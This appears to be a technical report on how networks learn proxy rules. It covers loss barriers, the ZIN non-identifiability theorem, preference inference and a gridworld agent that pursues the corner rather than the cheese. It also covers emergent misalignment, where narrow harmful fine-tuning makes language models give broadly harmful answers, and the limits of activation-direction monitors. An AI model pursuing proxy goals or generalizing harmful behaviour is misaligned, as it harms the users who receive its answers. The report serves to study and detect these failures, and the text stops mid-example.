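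The comparison needs several things besides a diagnostic test set:

- **Many models.** A developer with one network has nothing to compare it with, and a set that happened to contain only one strategy would show no split. Comparing every pair among 100 models took 114 hours of GPU time.
- **A shared starting point.** The copies all began from the same pretrained BERT. Two networks trained from scratch can have a barrier between them just because their hidden units are in a different order.
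- **A training method that leaves barriers.** Copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, formed no clear clusters. The clusters in BERT also largely disappeared when the researchers trained the final layer first and then the whole network.

The two clusters also differed slightly in accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, and in the question task, in-distribution performance predicted the barriers better than the diagnostic set did. Some of the split may therefore reflect how good the models are overall rather than which strategy they learned.

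Two models can learn different rules and still have no loss barrier between them. In the worked example, a linear model's loss is convex in its weights, so there is never a barrier between the intended-feature model and the shortcut model, although they disagree on every flipped input. A low-loss curved path is even weaker evidence that two models learned the same rule. Scimeca and colleagues connected a colour network to an orientation network by a curve along which the loss on the diagonal data stayed near zero, even though the network switched from one cue to the other somewhere along it.

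### When the easier rule is the intended one

Apart from the barriers, these signals mostly track which rule is easier for a given network to learn or represent. A rule can be easier because it needs fewer weights, its feature is larger in the input, or more of the training examples fit it, and each of these can be true whether or not the designers intended the rule.

A network can favour a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied these two properties separately. In one setting, the intended feature gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut far more than the best possible classifier would. This effect was larger in deeper networks, and larger in nonlinear networks than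 in linear ones. A ResNet-18 also relied too much on the larger of two coloured shapes in an image, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why image classifiers often use the background, which usually covers more of the image than the object does.

A low norm or a flat minimum is therefore good evidence for the intended rule only when that rule is also the easiest one that fits the data. This is true of modular addition if the training set is large enough, and of the pictures of shapes if the designers want to sort by colour rather than orientation. Designers can sometimes make the intended rule the easiest one, but only if they know what the shortcut is. They can then use methods such as rescaling the inputs, as in the worked example, or choosing an architecture that can't represent the shortcut.

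## Can training data and weights settle which rule was intended?

No number computed from the weights, the training data and the training run can by itself settle which rule the designers intended, because two groups of designers can intend different rules while using exactly the same data. A better signal than the norm, the margin or sharpness might still reveal which rule the network learned.

### Two worlds with the same training data

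Suppose that a network sorts pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. Each picture shows a 0 or a 1, in red or green. In world A, the designers want the network to go by shape. In world B, they want it to go by colour. The labels are noisy, so neither feature always matches them. The training set is the same in both worlds:

| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Share of pictures |
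|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

The argument then goes as follows:

1. The designers in both worlds train the same architecture on this training set, with the same settings and random seed.
2. Training is a computation on these inputs, so it produces the same weights in both worlds.
3. A training-only signal depends only on the weights, the training data and the training run, so it has the same value in both worlds.
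4. Suppose that the network learned to go by colour. This is the intended rule in world B but a proxy in world A.
5. If the signal's value leads to the verdict "intended", the verdict is wrong in world A. If it leads to the verdict "proxy", the verdict is wrong in world B.

Randomizing the verdict doesn't help. If a test returns "intended" with probability p, it is right with probability p in world B and 1 − p in world A, so it can't be right more than half the time in both worlds.

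The argument assumes that the designers' wishes do not affect the training set or the settings. If the designers in world A turned the pictures grey before training, the two networks would differ, but only because they had used their knowledge of the intended rule.

### The ZIN theorem

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs of worlds are not rare, using a causal version of the problem. It calls a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, because its relationship with the label then stays the same when other circumstances change. It calls all other features spurious. The data comes from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, but the learner sees only the pooled inputs and labels.

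The digit example is theirs. Two different processes produce the shares in the table above:

| | World A: shape determines the label | World B: colour determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
| Colour matches the label | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both environments |

With equal amounts of data from the two environments, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time in both worlds. Both features match in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of pictures in each world. The shares of pictures where only shape matches, only colour matches, or neither matches are also the same in both worlds.

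Theorem 1 generalizes the example. For any pooled distribution that such a process generates, another process generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the first process. The proof reverses the order of events. In world A, the shape comes first, then the label, then the colour. The same data results from drawing the colour first, then the label given the colour, then the shape given both:

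P(shape) · P(label | shape) · P(colour | label, shape) = P(colour) · P(label | colour) · P(shape | label, colour)

Both sides equal the joint probability of the three, so even unlimited data of this kind can't reveal which order is the real one.

The theorem assumes a causal process without loops, in which each variable depends on its causes and independent noise. It also assumes that the input preserves all the information in the features, and that the spurious features and the label have a nonzero joint probability. Its most debatable assumption is that any such process could be the real one. Knowledge from outside the dataset can rule some out. For example, someone who knows that the labels existed before anyone coloured the digits can rule out world B.

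The theorem is also about causes rather than intentions. Designers usually want a model to rely on causes because causal relationships last, but that is the designers' choice, and they also choose how widely the relationships have to hold. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that every correlation would be spurious if it had to hold in every possible distribution, since some distribution always breaks it.

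In the digit example, shape and colour point to different labels in 32.5% of the training pictures. The training data can therefore be ambiguous even when a proxy sometimes disagrees with the intended rule.

Lin and colleagues tested this by building a dataset for each world. They made the spurious feature match the label in only 10% of the test pictures. The table shows test accuracy.

| Method | Knows the environments? | World A (shape) | World B (colour) |
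|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the invariant feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure (LfF) | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Ordinary training relied on colour in both worlds. Its training accuracy was 86.4% in one and 86.3% in the other, so accuracy could not be used to tell which network would fail. LfF, which gives more weight to examples that a simpler model gets wrong, also relied mainly on colour. EIIL, which uses a first model's mistakes to infer which environment each example came from, relied on shape in both worlds and so failed in world B. IRM looks for features on which one classifier is the best choice in every environment. It found the right feature both times because it was given the true environments.

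### Goals that tie throughout training

Friedl and colleagues describe a similar problem for agents, which they call goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the two goals have exactly the same optimal policies in every training distribution. CoinRun's ordinary levels come close to meeting this condition.

Lemma 1 in Friedl and colleagues' paper concerns a training method that could produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. The method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if the environment is ambiguous between the training goal and a second goal, and if every optimal policy for the second goal does very badly on the training goal in some new distribution. To prove this, they consider an agent that is optimal for the second goal everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for the training goal on the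 training distributions, so the method could have produced it. In the new distribution, it pursues the second goal and does very badly on the training goal.

The lemma shows what can happen, not how likely it is. Real training methods often strongly favour some rules over others that fit equally well, as Scimeca and colleagues found for colour. The lemma would not apply to a method that reliably favoured the intended goal. It also would not apply to one that rejected some agents because of their weights, since the impossibility result covers only strategies that depend on behaviour. But developers would still have to know which agents to reject, and the two-worlds argument shows that they can't learn this from the weights without further information.

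Flawed feedback can also favor the proxy over the intended rule. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every optimal agent learns to give the answer the evaluator would give, even when that answer is false.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Designers express their intentions partly through behaviour, such as the labels they choose or the tasks they demonstrate. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why looking for the simplest explanation of this behaviour fails to identify the intended rule if nobody knows how the designers' choices relate to their preferences.

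They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy.

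They then add a preference for simple explanations and measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Three degenerate pairs turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always outputs π.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
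- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Given the simplest pair that explains the behaviour, a short program can run the pair's planner on its reward function to get π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest pair.

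The same reasoning shows that a reward function and its opposite are about equally simple. If (p, R) explains a person's behaviour, so does the assumption that the person wants the reverse of R and plans in exactly the wrong way, which takes only two changes of sign to describe. A system that adopted the wrong explanation would work against what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to include details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined an acceptable explanation. The proofs assume that the observer knows the person's entire policy and the environment, and that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly.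 In a contrived language, the true explanation could have the shortest description.

These explanations all predict the same behaviour everywhere, so new situations can't separate them the way they can separate shape from colour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, points out that the choice between such theories matters for preferences but not for prediction. A developer can therefore ignore the problem if they only want to predict where an agent will go, but not if they want to work out the designers' goal from their labels.

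The proofs don't cover an observer who can also inspect how the planning works. Developers can inspect a network this way, at least in principle, but its weights contain no separate record of what the designers wanted.

### Reading the learned rule and letting a person judge it

None of these results rules out a signal that shows which rule a network learned. In the digit example, "this network goes by colour" is true in both worlds, and the designers can compare that rule with the one they want. They would use the signal to answer one of the three questions from the start of the report, and their knowledge of what they want to answer another.

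This would be useful even though it needs a person, because the designers would only have to recognize the shortcut as wrong, not think of it in advance. They might also be able to judge a rule when they can't label the examples that reveal it. For instance, the engineer in the earlier code-checking example still knows whether the model should predict correctness or the engineer's own opinion. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to provide this kind of feedback.

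The signal's output would have to be something a person can judge, such as the name of a feature rather than a single number.

The argument also allows informed guesses. If designers want shape in nine out of ten similar projects, then guessing "proxy" for networks that classify by colour will be right 90% of the time. That accuracy comes from knowing what designers usually want, and the guess is still wrong whenever the intended rule is colour.

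*FiLoRA* (2026) illustrates how easily outside knowledge gets mixed in with a measurement. It compared how well labels could be separated using only features the researchers considered relevant (core features) and using only spurious ones. One measure barely differed between the two, and in several cases the spurious features did as well or better. A second measure, based on distance, was higher for the core features on every dataset. That result doesn't show that the measure can identify the intended features, because designers with the opposite intention would have called the same features spurious, and the spurious features would then have had the higher scores.

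### Splitting the data by environment

In the digit example, a record of which environment each picture came from lets us tell world A from world B. Shape's match rate stays constant across environments in world A, and colour's does in world B. Someone has to collect this record, and the environments have to differ in the right way.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate how much difference is necessary. In one of their models, the label influences the spurious features to a different degree in each environment. If it influences them equally everywhere, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. Otherwise, under further assumptions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

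k(d − k) / (E · γ²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of invariant ones, E is the number of environments, and γ measures how much the spurious features vary between environments. Reducing γ from 0.6 to 0.1 makes the requirement 36 times as large. In a synthetic test, the same reduction lowered the share of correctly chosen features from 100% to 20%. With four invariant features out of 20, random choice would also average 20%.

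Finding the features can also take too much computation. If a certain search problem is as hard as Zhou and colleagues assume, in some cases exhaustive search can find the features from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can. In their synthetic tests, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

IRM helped modestly on real pictures. On Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 68% to 74% when the environments shared a strong bias. Without that bias, ordinary training reached 84% and IRM 86%, so most of the improvement came from better data.

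Invariance can also discard features that the designers want. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give an example in which the label is

y = x₁ + c · x₂ + noise

where c is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. Both inputs cause the label, but a method that insists on invariance keeps only x₁. If x₂ and the noise have equal variance, this doubles the average squared error compared with a model that knows c. Grouping environments with the same c would solve the problem, but without further information the cost of finding the right groups grows exponentially. With 20 environments, there are more than 500,000 ways to form two groups.

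When nobody recorded the environments, Lin and colleagues infer them from an additional variable, such as the time or place of each observation. They prove that this works under two main conditions. Once the invariant features are known, the variable must add no information about the label. And for each spurious feature, there must be a way to split the data by the variable so that the feature's relationship with the label differs between the groups. Checking these conditions requires knowledge of how the data arose.

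In one test, models had to detect smiles in celebrity photographs, with gender as the shortcut. Accuracy on the worst test set was 47.6% with ordinary training. It was the same when the method could use one additional annotation, such as whether the person looked young, but rose to 67.3% with seven annotations. IRM, which was given the true environments, reached 75.0%.

### Labelling a few distinguishing examples

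A small number of labelled examples can be enough if developers already have a list of candidate rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains one network with several output heads that fit the training data in different ways, then uses labelled examples from the new setting to choose between them. For N heads, the number of labels that guarantees the right choice with probability at least 1 − δ is

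m = 2 · ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. With two heads, an error difference of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this gives 36 labels. Twenty heads would need only 54, but two heads whose error rates differ by 0.1 would need 877. Adding candidates is therefore cheap, while separating rules that rarely disagree is expensive.

The formula finds the best rule on the list, but the list may not include the intended rule. Someone also has to obtain inputs from the new setting and label them correctly.

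Robot experiments show that the learner must also be able to use the examples. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), people's corrections to a robot arm's movements left it unclear whether the arm should avoid a laptop or just the area where the laptop stood. No model learned from these corrections that the laptop mattered. When the examples instead involved moving the laptop away, one model learned roughly the right feature. Two others reacted to too wide an area, and a fourth still didn't connect the feature with the laptop.

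### Assuming that the intended rule is simpler

This assumption requires no additional data. It gives the right answer in world B, where ordinary training tends to produce the colour rule and the designers intended that rule, but the wrong answer in world A.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a network initially learns the shortcut faster. In a simplified model, this happens when

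βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If α is 0.95, the shortcut only has to be about 11% stronger.

Some methods therefore assume the opposite, that whatever a network learns first is the shortcut. EIIL does this, which is why it succeeded in world A and failed in world B. Developers have to choose between the two assumptions using what they know about the task, and they can't detect a wrong choice from the training data.

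### Writing the goal down

Language models can also learn from a description of the goal. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model specification, a text that sets out how a model should behave. This training came after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour.

The toy example in *Model Spec Midtraining* closely resembles the two worlds. Two models received the same fine-tuning on chats that expressed preferences for certain cheeses. One model's specification explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's by support for American products. Each model generalized according to the value in its own specification. The specifications determined which value each model learned by becoming part of the training data, so the two models no longer had the same data or weights.

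A description can itself be ambiguous. Anthropic researchers examined a model specification and found contradictions and passages open to several interpretations. The effect of training on a description may also fade. In early experiments, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested training on documents about misaligned AI rather than on a specification. The documents made a model less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and it did not carry over to more realistic tests.

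A description can instead help developers decide what to ask. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, which suggests that the person wasn't controlling them. High variance can also be normal for a feature, so a language model first uses the task description to judge which features are relevant. If the description leaves out something the person cares about, the robot may never ask about it.

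## What do the signals show in agents and fine-tuned language models?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from classifiers and small algorithmic tasks, but goal misgeneralization happens in agents. A related problem affects language models, which sometimes learn much broader behaviour than they need to fit their fine-tuning data. Researchers have begun to check whether the solution that training tends to produce in these systems is also the simpler or more stable one. In the two best-studied cases it is, but it isn't the solution the designers would want.

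### Going to the corner before going to the cheese

Elliott and colleagues extended the theory of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures a solution's complexity, from prediction to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with regret, which is the best achievable average return minus the agent's own:

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

Their idealized learner gives each setting of the weights w a probability proportional to a prior times exp(−n · Gₙ(w)), where Gₙ is the regret estimated from n episodes. Other versions of the agent may have produced those episodes, so the estimate weights each episode by how much likelier the agent with weights w would be to produce it. For this learner, the free energy near a minimum has the same form as in supervised learning:

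F ≈ n · Gₙ + λ · log n

The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the optimal average return from its starting state. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. The proof needs a further condition to cover minima that are not global.

The experiment used a gridworld in which a mouse looks for cheese on an open 11 × 11 grid. Reaching the cheese on step T earns γ^(T−1), so shorter paths earn more when the discount factor γ is below 1. The cheese was in a random place in a fraction α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The main runs used α = 0.6, which puts the cheese in the corner in about 40% of episodes, although a caption in the paper gives about a third. There were only 14,520 states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

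The agents' behaviour changed in abrupt steps, with long plateaus between them. The table shows LLC estimates for 25 agents.

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

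At each transition, the regret dropped sharply and the LLC jumped, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The agents first learned to go to the corner, which is the simpler policy. If training had stopped during phase 2, it would have produced an agent that competently pursued the wrong goal.

Not every agent went through all three phases. The researchers chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 because these settings produced both transitions most often. At γ = 0.99 with α at 0.6 or 0.7, agents skipped phase 2. When the cheese was always in the corner, like the coin at the end of CoinRun's levels, agents learned to seek only the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had found the same result in the original version of this environment.

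In this gridworld, a low LLC therefore indicates that the agent learned the proxy, whereas people usually take low complexity as a good sign. A developer would also find it hard to classify a single agent by its LLC, because a value of 200, for example, is about 1.5 standard deviations from the means of both phase 2 and phase 3. In every run, the LLC fell gradually during phase 3, although the policy hardly changed.

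The developer would not need the LLC here, because the cheese is away from the corner in most training episodes and the regret already separates the phases. A training-only signal would be useful if the cheese were always in the corner. But the LLC depends on the regret function used to compute it, and with corner-only levels, ignoring cheese elsewhere would add no regret. The values in the table come from α = 0.6, so they don't show whether the LLC would distinguish the two goals if every training level had the cheese in the corner.

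The training settings were informative too. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of training steps an agent takes to get from phase 1 to phase 2:

steps ≈ −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives about 990 steps. It explained 99.3% of the variation, and its largest error was 9.1%. These figures describe the runs used to fit the formula, and someone had to observe the phases before timing them.

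### How much data does it take to abandon a proxy?

The free energy formula makes it possible to calculate when the idealized learner would switch from a proxy to the intended rule. Suppose that the proxy's average loss is 0.001 higher but its LLC is lower by 5. Then

F(proxy) − F(intended) = 0.001 · n − 5 · ln n

The learner assigns the proxy a higher probability than the intended rule while this difference is negative. With 1,000 examples the difference is −33.5, which makes the proxy more than 100 trillion times as probable. The two terms are equal when n / ln n = 5,000, at about 54,500 examples. With 100,000 examples the difference is +42.4, and the intended rule is far more probable.

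For agents, the difference in regret depends on how often training includes distinguishing levels. If the proxy loses 0.5 of the return on each such level and these levels make up 1% of training, its regret is 0.005 higher. With the same difference of 5 in LLC, the switch then comes at about 9,100 episodes. If the levels make up only 0.1% of training, it comes at about 117,000 episodes, almost thirteen times as many.

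If training never distinguishes between the rules, the loss terms cancel and the difference is −5 · ln n. The rule with the lower LLC is then favored at every sample size, whether or not the designers intended it, and its advantage grows with more data.

The preference for the lower LLC may not hold at every sample size, because the formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to learning programs from examples, predicts that some of these terms matter. With few examples, the prior could reverse the preference.

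More data doesn't always help even if it does separate the rules. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe a similar trade-off in terms of compression. Their ideal learner minimizes the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on N training examples:

total cost = bits for the rule + N × extra bits per example

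One rule for classifying birds uses the background, and another uses the bird itself. A third also uses subtle signs of where each photograph was taken, which improve predictions on the training sources but may fail elsewhere. The numbers below are invented.

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Extra bits per example | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.30 | Below 5,000 |
| Bird | 1,100 | 0.10 | 5,000 to 200,000 |
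| Bird and signs of the source | 11,100 | 0.05 | Above 200,000 |

The learner learns the intended rule only when the amount of data is within a certain range. With less data it uses a simple shortcut, and with more it learns a complicated one. Marty and colleagues tested this idea on handwritten digits with two added cues: a colour that was easy to use, and watermarks that predicted the label well but took many examples to memorize. They report that neural networks used these features in the order the theory predicted.

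In the cheese gridworld, the intended goal was the most complex of the learned policies, but in this example it has intermediate complexity. A developer therefore could not identify the intended rule by picking the one with the lowest or highest complexity.

### Does gradient training follow the formula?

These calculations describe an idealized learner that weighs all possible parameter settings at once, while ordinary training follows a single path from a random start. Elliott and colleagues treat the number of episodes the agent has seen as n, but they present this as an analogy and leave the exact relationship open. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, calls it "a central open question" whether this geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds.

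Some results suggest that stochastic gradient descent partly matches Bayesian inference. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model its late stage as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, with reasonable training settings, the weights settle locally into something like a Bayesian distribution, adjusted for which regions training can reach. A model could therefore learn a proxy even if the intended rule has lower free energy, because training might not be able to reach that rule from its starting point.

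In the small toy model studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), the known transitions during training lowered the loss and raised the LLC, as expected and as in the gridworld. Free energy calculations suggested that an ideal Bayesian learner would make some of the same transitions as its sample grew. According to the paper, these predictions are more reliable for transitions at large sample sizes, where the omitted constants and small errors in the LLC matter less.

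The evidence therefore gives some reason to expect that a model will learn a simple proxy before a more complex intended rule, but the figure of 54,500 examples does not predict when a real network would switch from one to the other.

### Why narrow fine-tuning can produce broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a kind of overgeneralization in language models. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful examples from a narrow field, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and it starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. At least two rules fit the medical examples, a narrow rule to give bad advice only on medical questions and a general rule to behave badly everywhere. The two rules lead to different answers when the model is asked about other subjects.

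Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared narrow and general misalignment. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. When the researchers mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned even when bad medical advice was only a sixth of the data. Eliminating general misalignment this way required twelve good examples for each bad one, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so mixing did not isolate the narrow rule.

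Adding a penalty to the training loss produced the narrow solution. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models on questions from other fields, so it discouraged the model from changing its behaviour there. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

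If the penalty was too weak, the model could still give no misaligned answers at first, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. The model had learned the general rule, and the penalty had only weakened it enough that the test questions no longer revealed it.

The researchers trained three pairs of narrow and general solutions. One pair used a single vector added to the model's internal state. The other two used LoRA adapters of different sizes, which are small trainable matrices added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. They then ran three tests:

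- **Norm and loss.** They scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions.
- **Perturbation.** They replaced the trained weights x with √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y, where y is noise at right angles to x. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
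- **Continued training.** They started from the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and kept training. The model went back to the general solution.

So the general solution had a lower training loss, a smaller norm and less sensitivity to noise. A developer who chose between the two models by any of these signals would pick the broadly misaligned one. In the free energy example, more data eventually favoured the intended rule because that rule fitted the data slightly better. Here the general solution fits the medical examples better, so more of the same examples would not favour the narrow rule in the same way.

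A model fits the medical examples better by learning to misbehave everywhere than by learning to misbehave only on medical questions. One untested explanation is that the narrow model has to recognize medical questions, and even rare failures can add a lot to cross-entropy loss. Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.55 in 95% of cases, but only 0.001 in the 5% where it fails to recognize the question. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.52, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.91. One objection is that language models should rarely fail to recognize a medical question.

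The signals helped explain which solution training would reach, but this required comparing both solutions. The researchers produced the narrow solution using questions from outside medicine, which are the inputs that distinguish the two rules. A developer with only the ordinary fine-tuned model could measure its norm and sharpness but could not interpret them without the narrow solution's values.

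### Looking for a better solution at the same loss

If fine-tuning can reach several solutions with similar training loss, some may be less misaligned than others, and a signal might identify the less misaligned ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model, on risky financial advice. They varied the learning rate schedule, which sets how the size of training steps changes over time. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others cycled it up and down.

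They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest lead in alignment score was 16 or 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but only about 2 points with 320 questions about harmful topics and about 4 with 200 ordinary user questions. Most of the apparent evidence of a better solution therefore came from having too few questions.

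Models with lower training loss tended to be more misaligned. The correlation between loss and alignment scores was 0.75 to 0.84 on the 320 harmful-topic questions and about 0.51 on the 200 ordinary ones. This makes training loss one of the more successful training-only signals, but only among runs with the same model and dataset. Some of the correlation may reflect the learning rate, since runs with higher learning rates could learn more from the financial data in the same time.

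A low training loss is a warning here only because the researchers already know that the data contains harmful advice. For most training sets, developers want a low loss. Data can also cause misalignment without being obviously harmful. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

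Zhang and colleagues did not measure sharpness, but they propose doing so as a next step. Their runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that behave alike. In either case, runs with equal loss differed little in alignment, which leaves little for sharpness to explain. A better test would need a method that produces models with equal loss but different alignment.

### Does a change in the weights mark the onset?

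Another possible warning is an abrupt change in the weights when a model becomes misaligned, which earlier experiments had reported in small LoRA adapters. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this change while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on alternating phases of risky and safe financial advice.

The researchers first reproduced emergent misalignment. The model then seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist a second round of risky advice. This suggested that the problem was easy to fix permanently, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the effect disappeared, and the recovered model could become misaligned again.

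To find abrupt changes in the weights, they compared the adapter's position v at training step t with its positions five steps earlier and later:

cosine similarity of (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

This measure equals −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. In the first phase it rose suddenly around step 200, but the rise did not match the changes in the model's answers. In later phases it rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned. Gradient size was no better as a signal. It was generally lower during training on safe advice, but it lacked the clear spike that earlier work had reported.

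Rao and colleagues conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is. They don't deny that it exists, and their evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset. Their evidence doesn't contradict the tests by Soligo and colleagues, which compared two finished solutions and so didn't depend on finding the moment when one replaced the other. But it weakens the case for an alarm triggered by a sudden change within a single training run.

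### Where will the misalignment appear?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) use the original model to predict which questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly. They average the original model's internal activations over the fine-tuning prompts, then measure how far a new prompt's activations are from that average, using one minus the cosine similarity.

They tested this on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, using 12 combinations of model and dataset. The closer a prompt was to the fine-tuning prompts, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning, so the pattern was not merely due to some prompts inviting more harmful answers.

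Li and colleagues calculated the correlation of −0.73 from group averages, after sorting the prompts by distance and putting them into groups of up to 20. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also report the best layer of each model, though they found the pattern in many layers. Zhang and colleagues used a different method on individual prompts. Their predictor used activations recorded before fine-tuning and explained 22% to 52% of the variation in harmlessness scores, but they had to fit it to scores from the fine-tuned model.

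The distance requires prompts from outside the training set, so it isn't a training-only signal, but it needs no labels and can be computed before fine-tuning begins. Its main weakness is that it depends only on the prompts, so every distance would be the same if the same medical questions came with good advice. It can therefore indicate where the effects of fine-tuning are likely to spread, but not whether those effects are harmful.

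Li and colleagues also found that the form of the data affects misalignment. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the code versions produced an average of 52.5% less misalignment.

Another proposed way to detect misalignment is to monitor a model's internal activations for a direction that represents it. Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets come to represent general misalignment as the same direction. If so, a developer could find the direction once and monitor every later model for it. Li and colleagues found very similar directions in models trained on medical and financial advice, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.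 A monitor based on one direction could therefore miss misalignment from training data in a different format.

### Predicting an agent's goal from its training history

The most accurate predictions of learned goals come from maze experiments in which Brown and Young recorded which of two objects each agent approached. These predictions use the agent's training history but not its weights. The main analysis covered 108 agents, of which 12 trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and 96 trained on one goal and then a second.

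An object's shape generally influenced agents more than its colour, and the cross shape had the strongest influence of all. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even when irrelevant to the new goal. If the two goals shared a feature, agents developed a stronger preference for that feature and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a simple model of learning. Each colour and each shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Each training stage raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target. In a simplified version, the object's colour and shape share the increase in proportion to the square of their salience. A feature's salience is how readily the network learns to value it.

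For example, suppose the target is 5 and shapes have twice the salience of colours, so shape receives four fifths of each increase. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

| After training on | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red ring as well | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |

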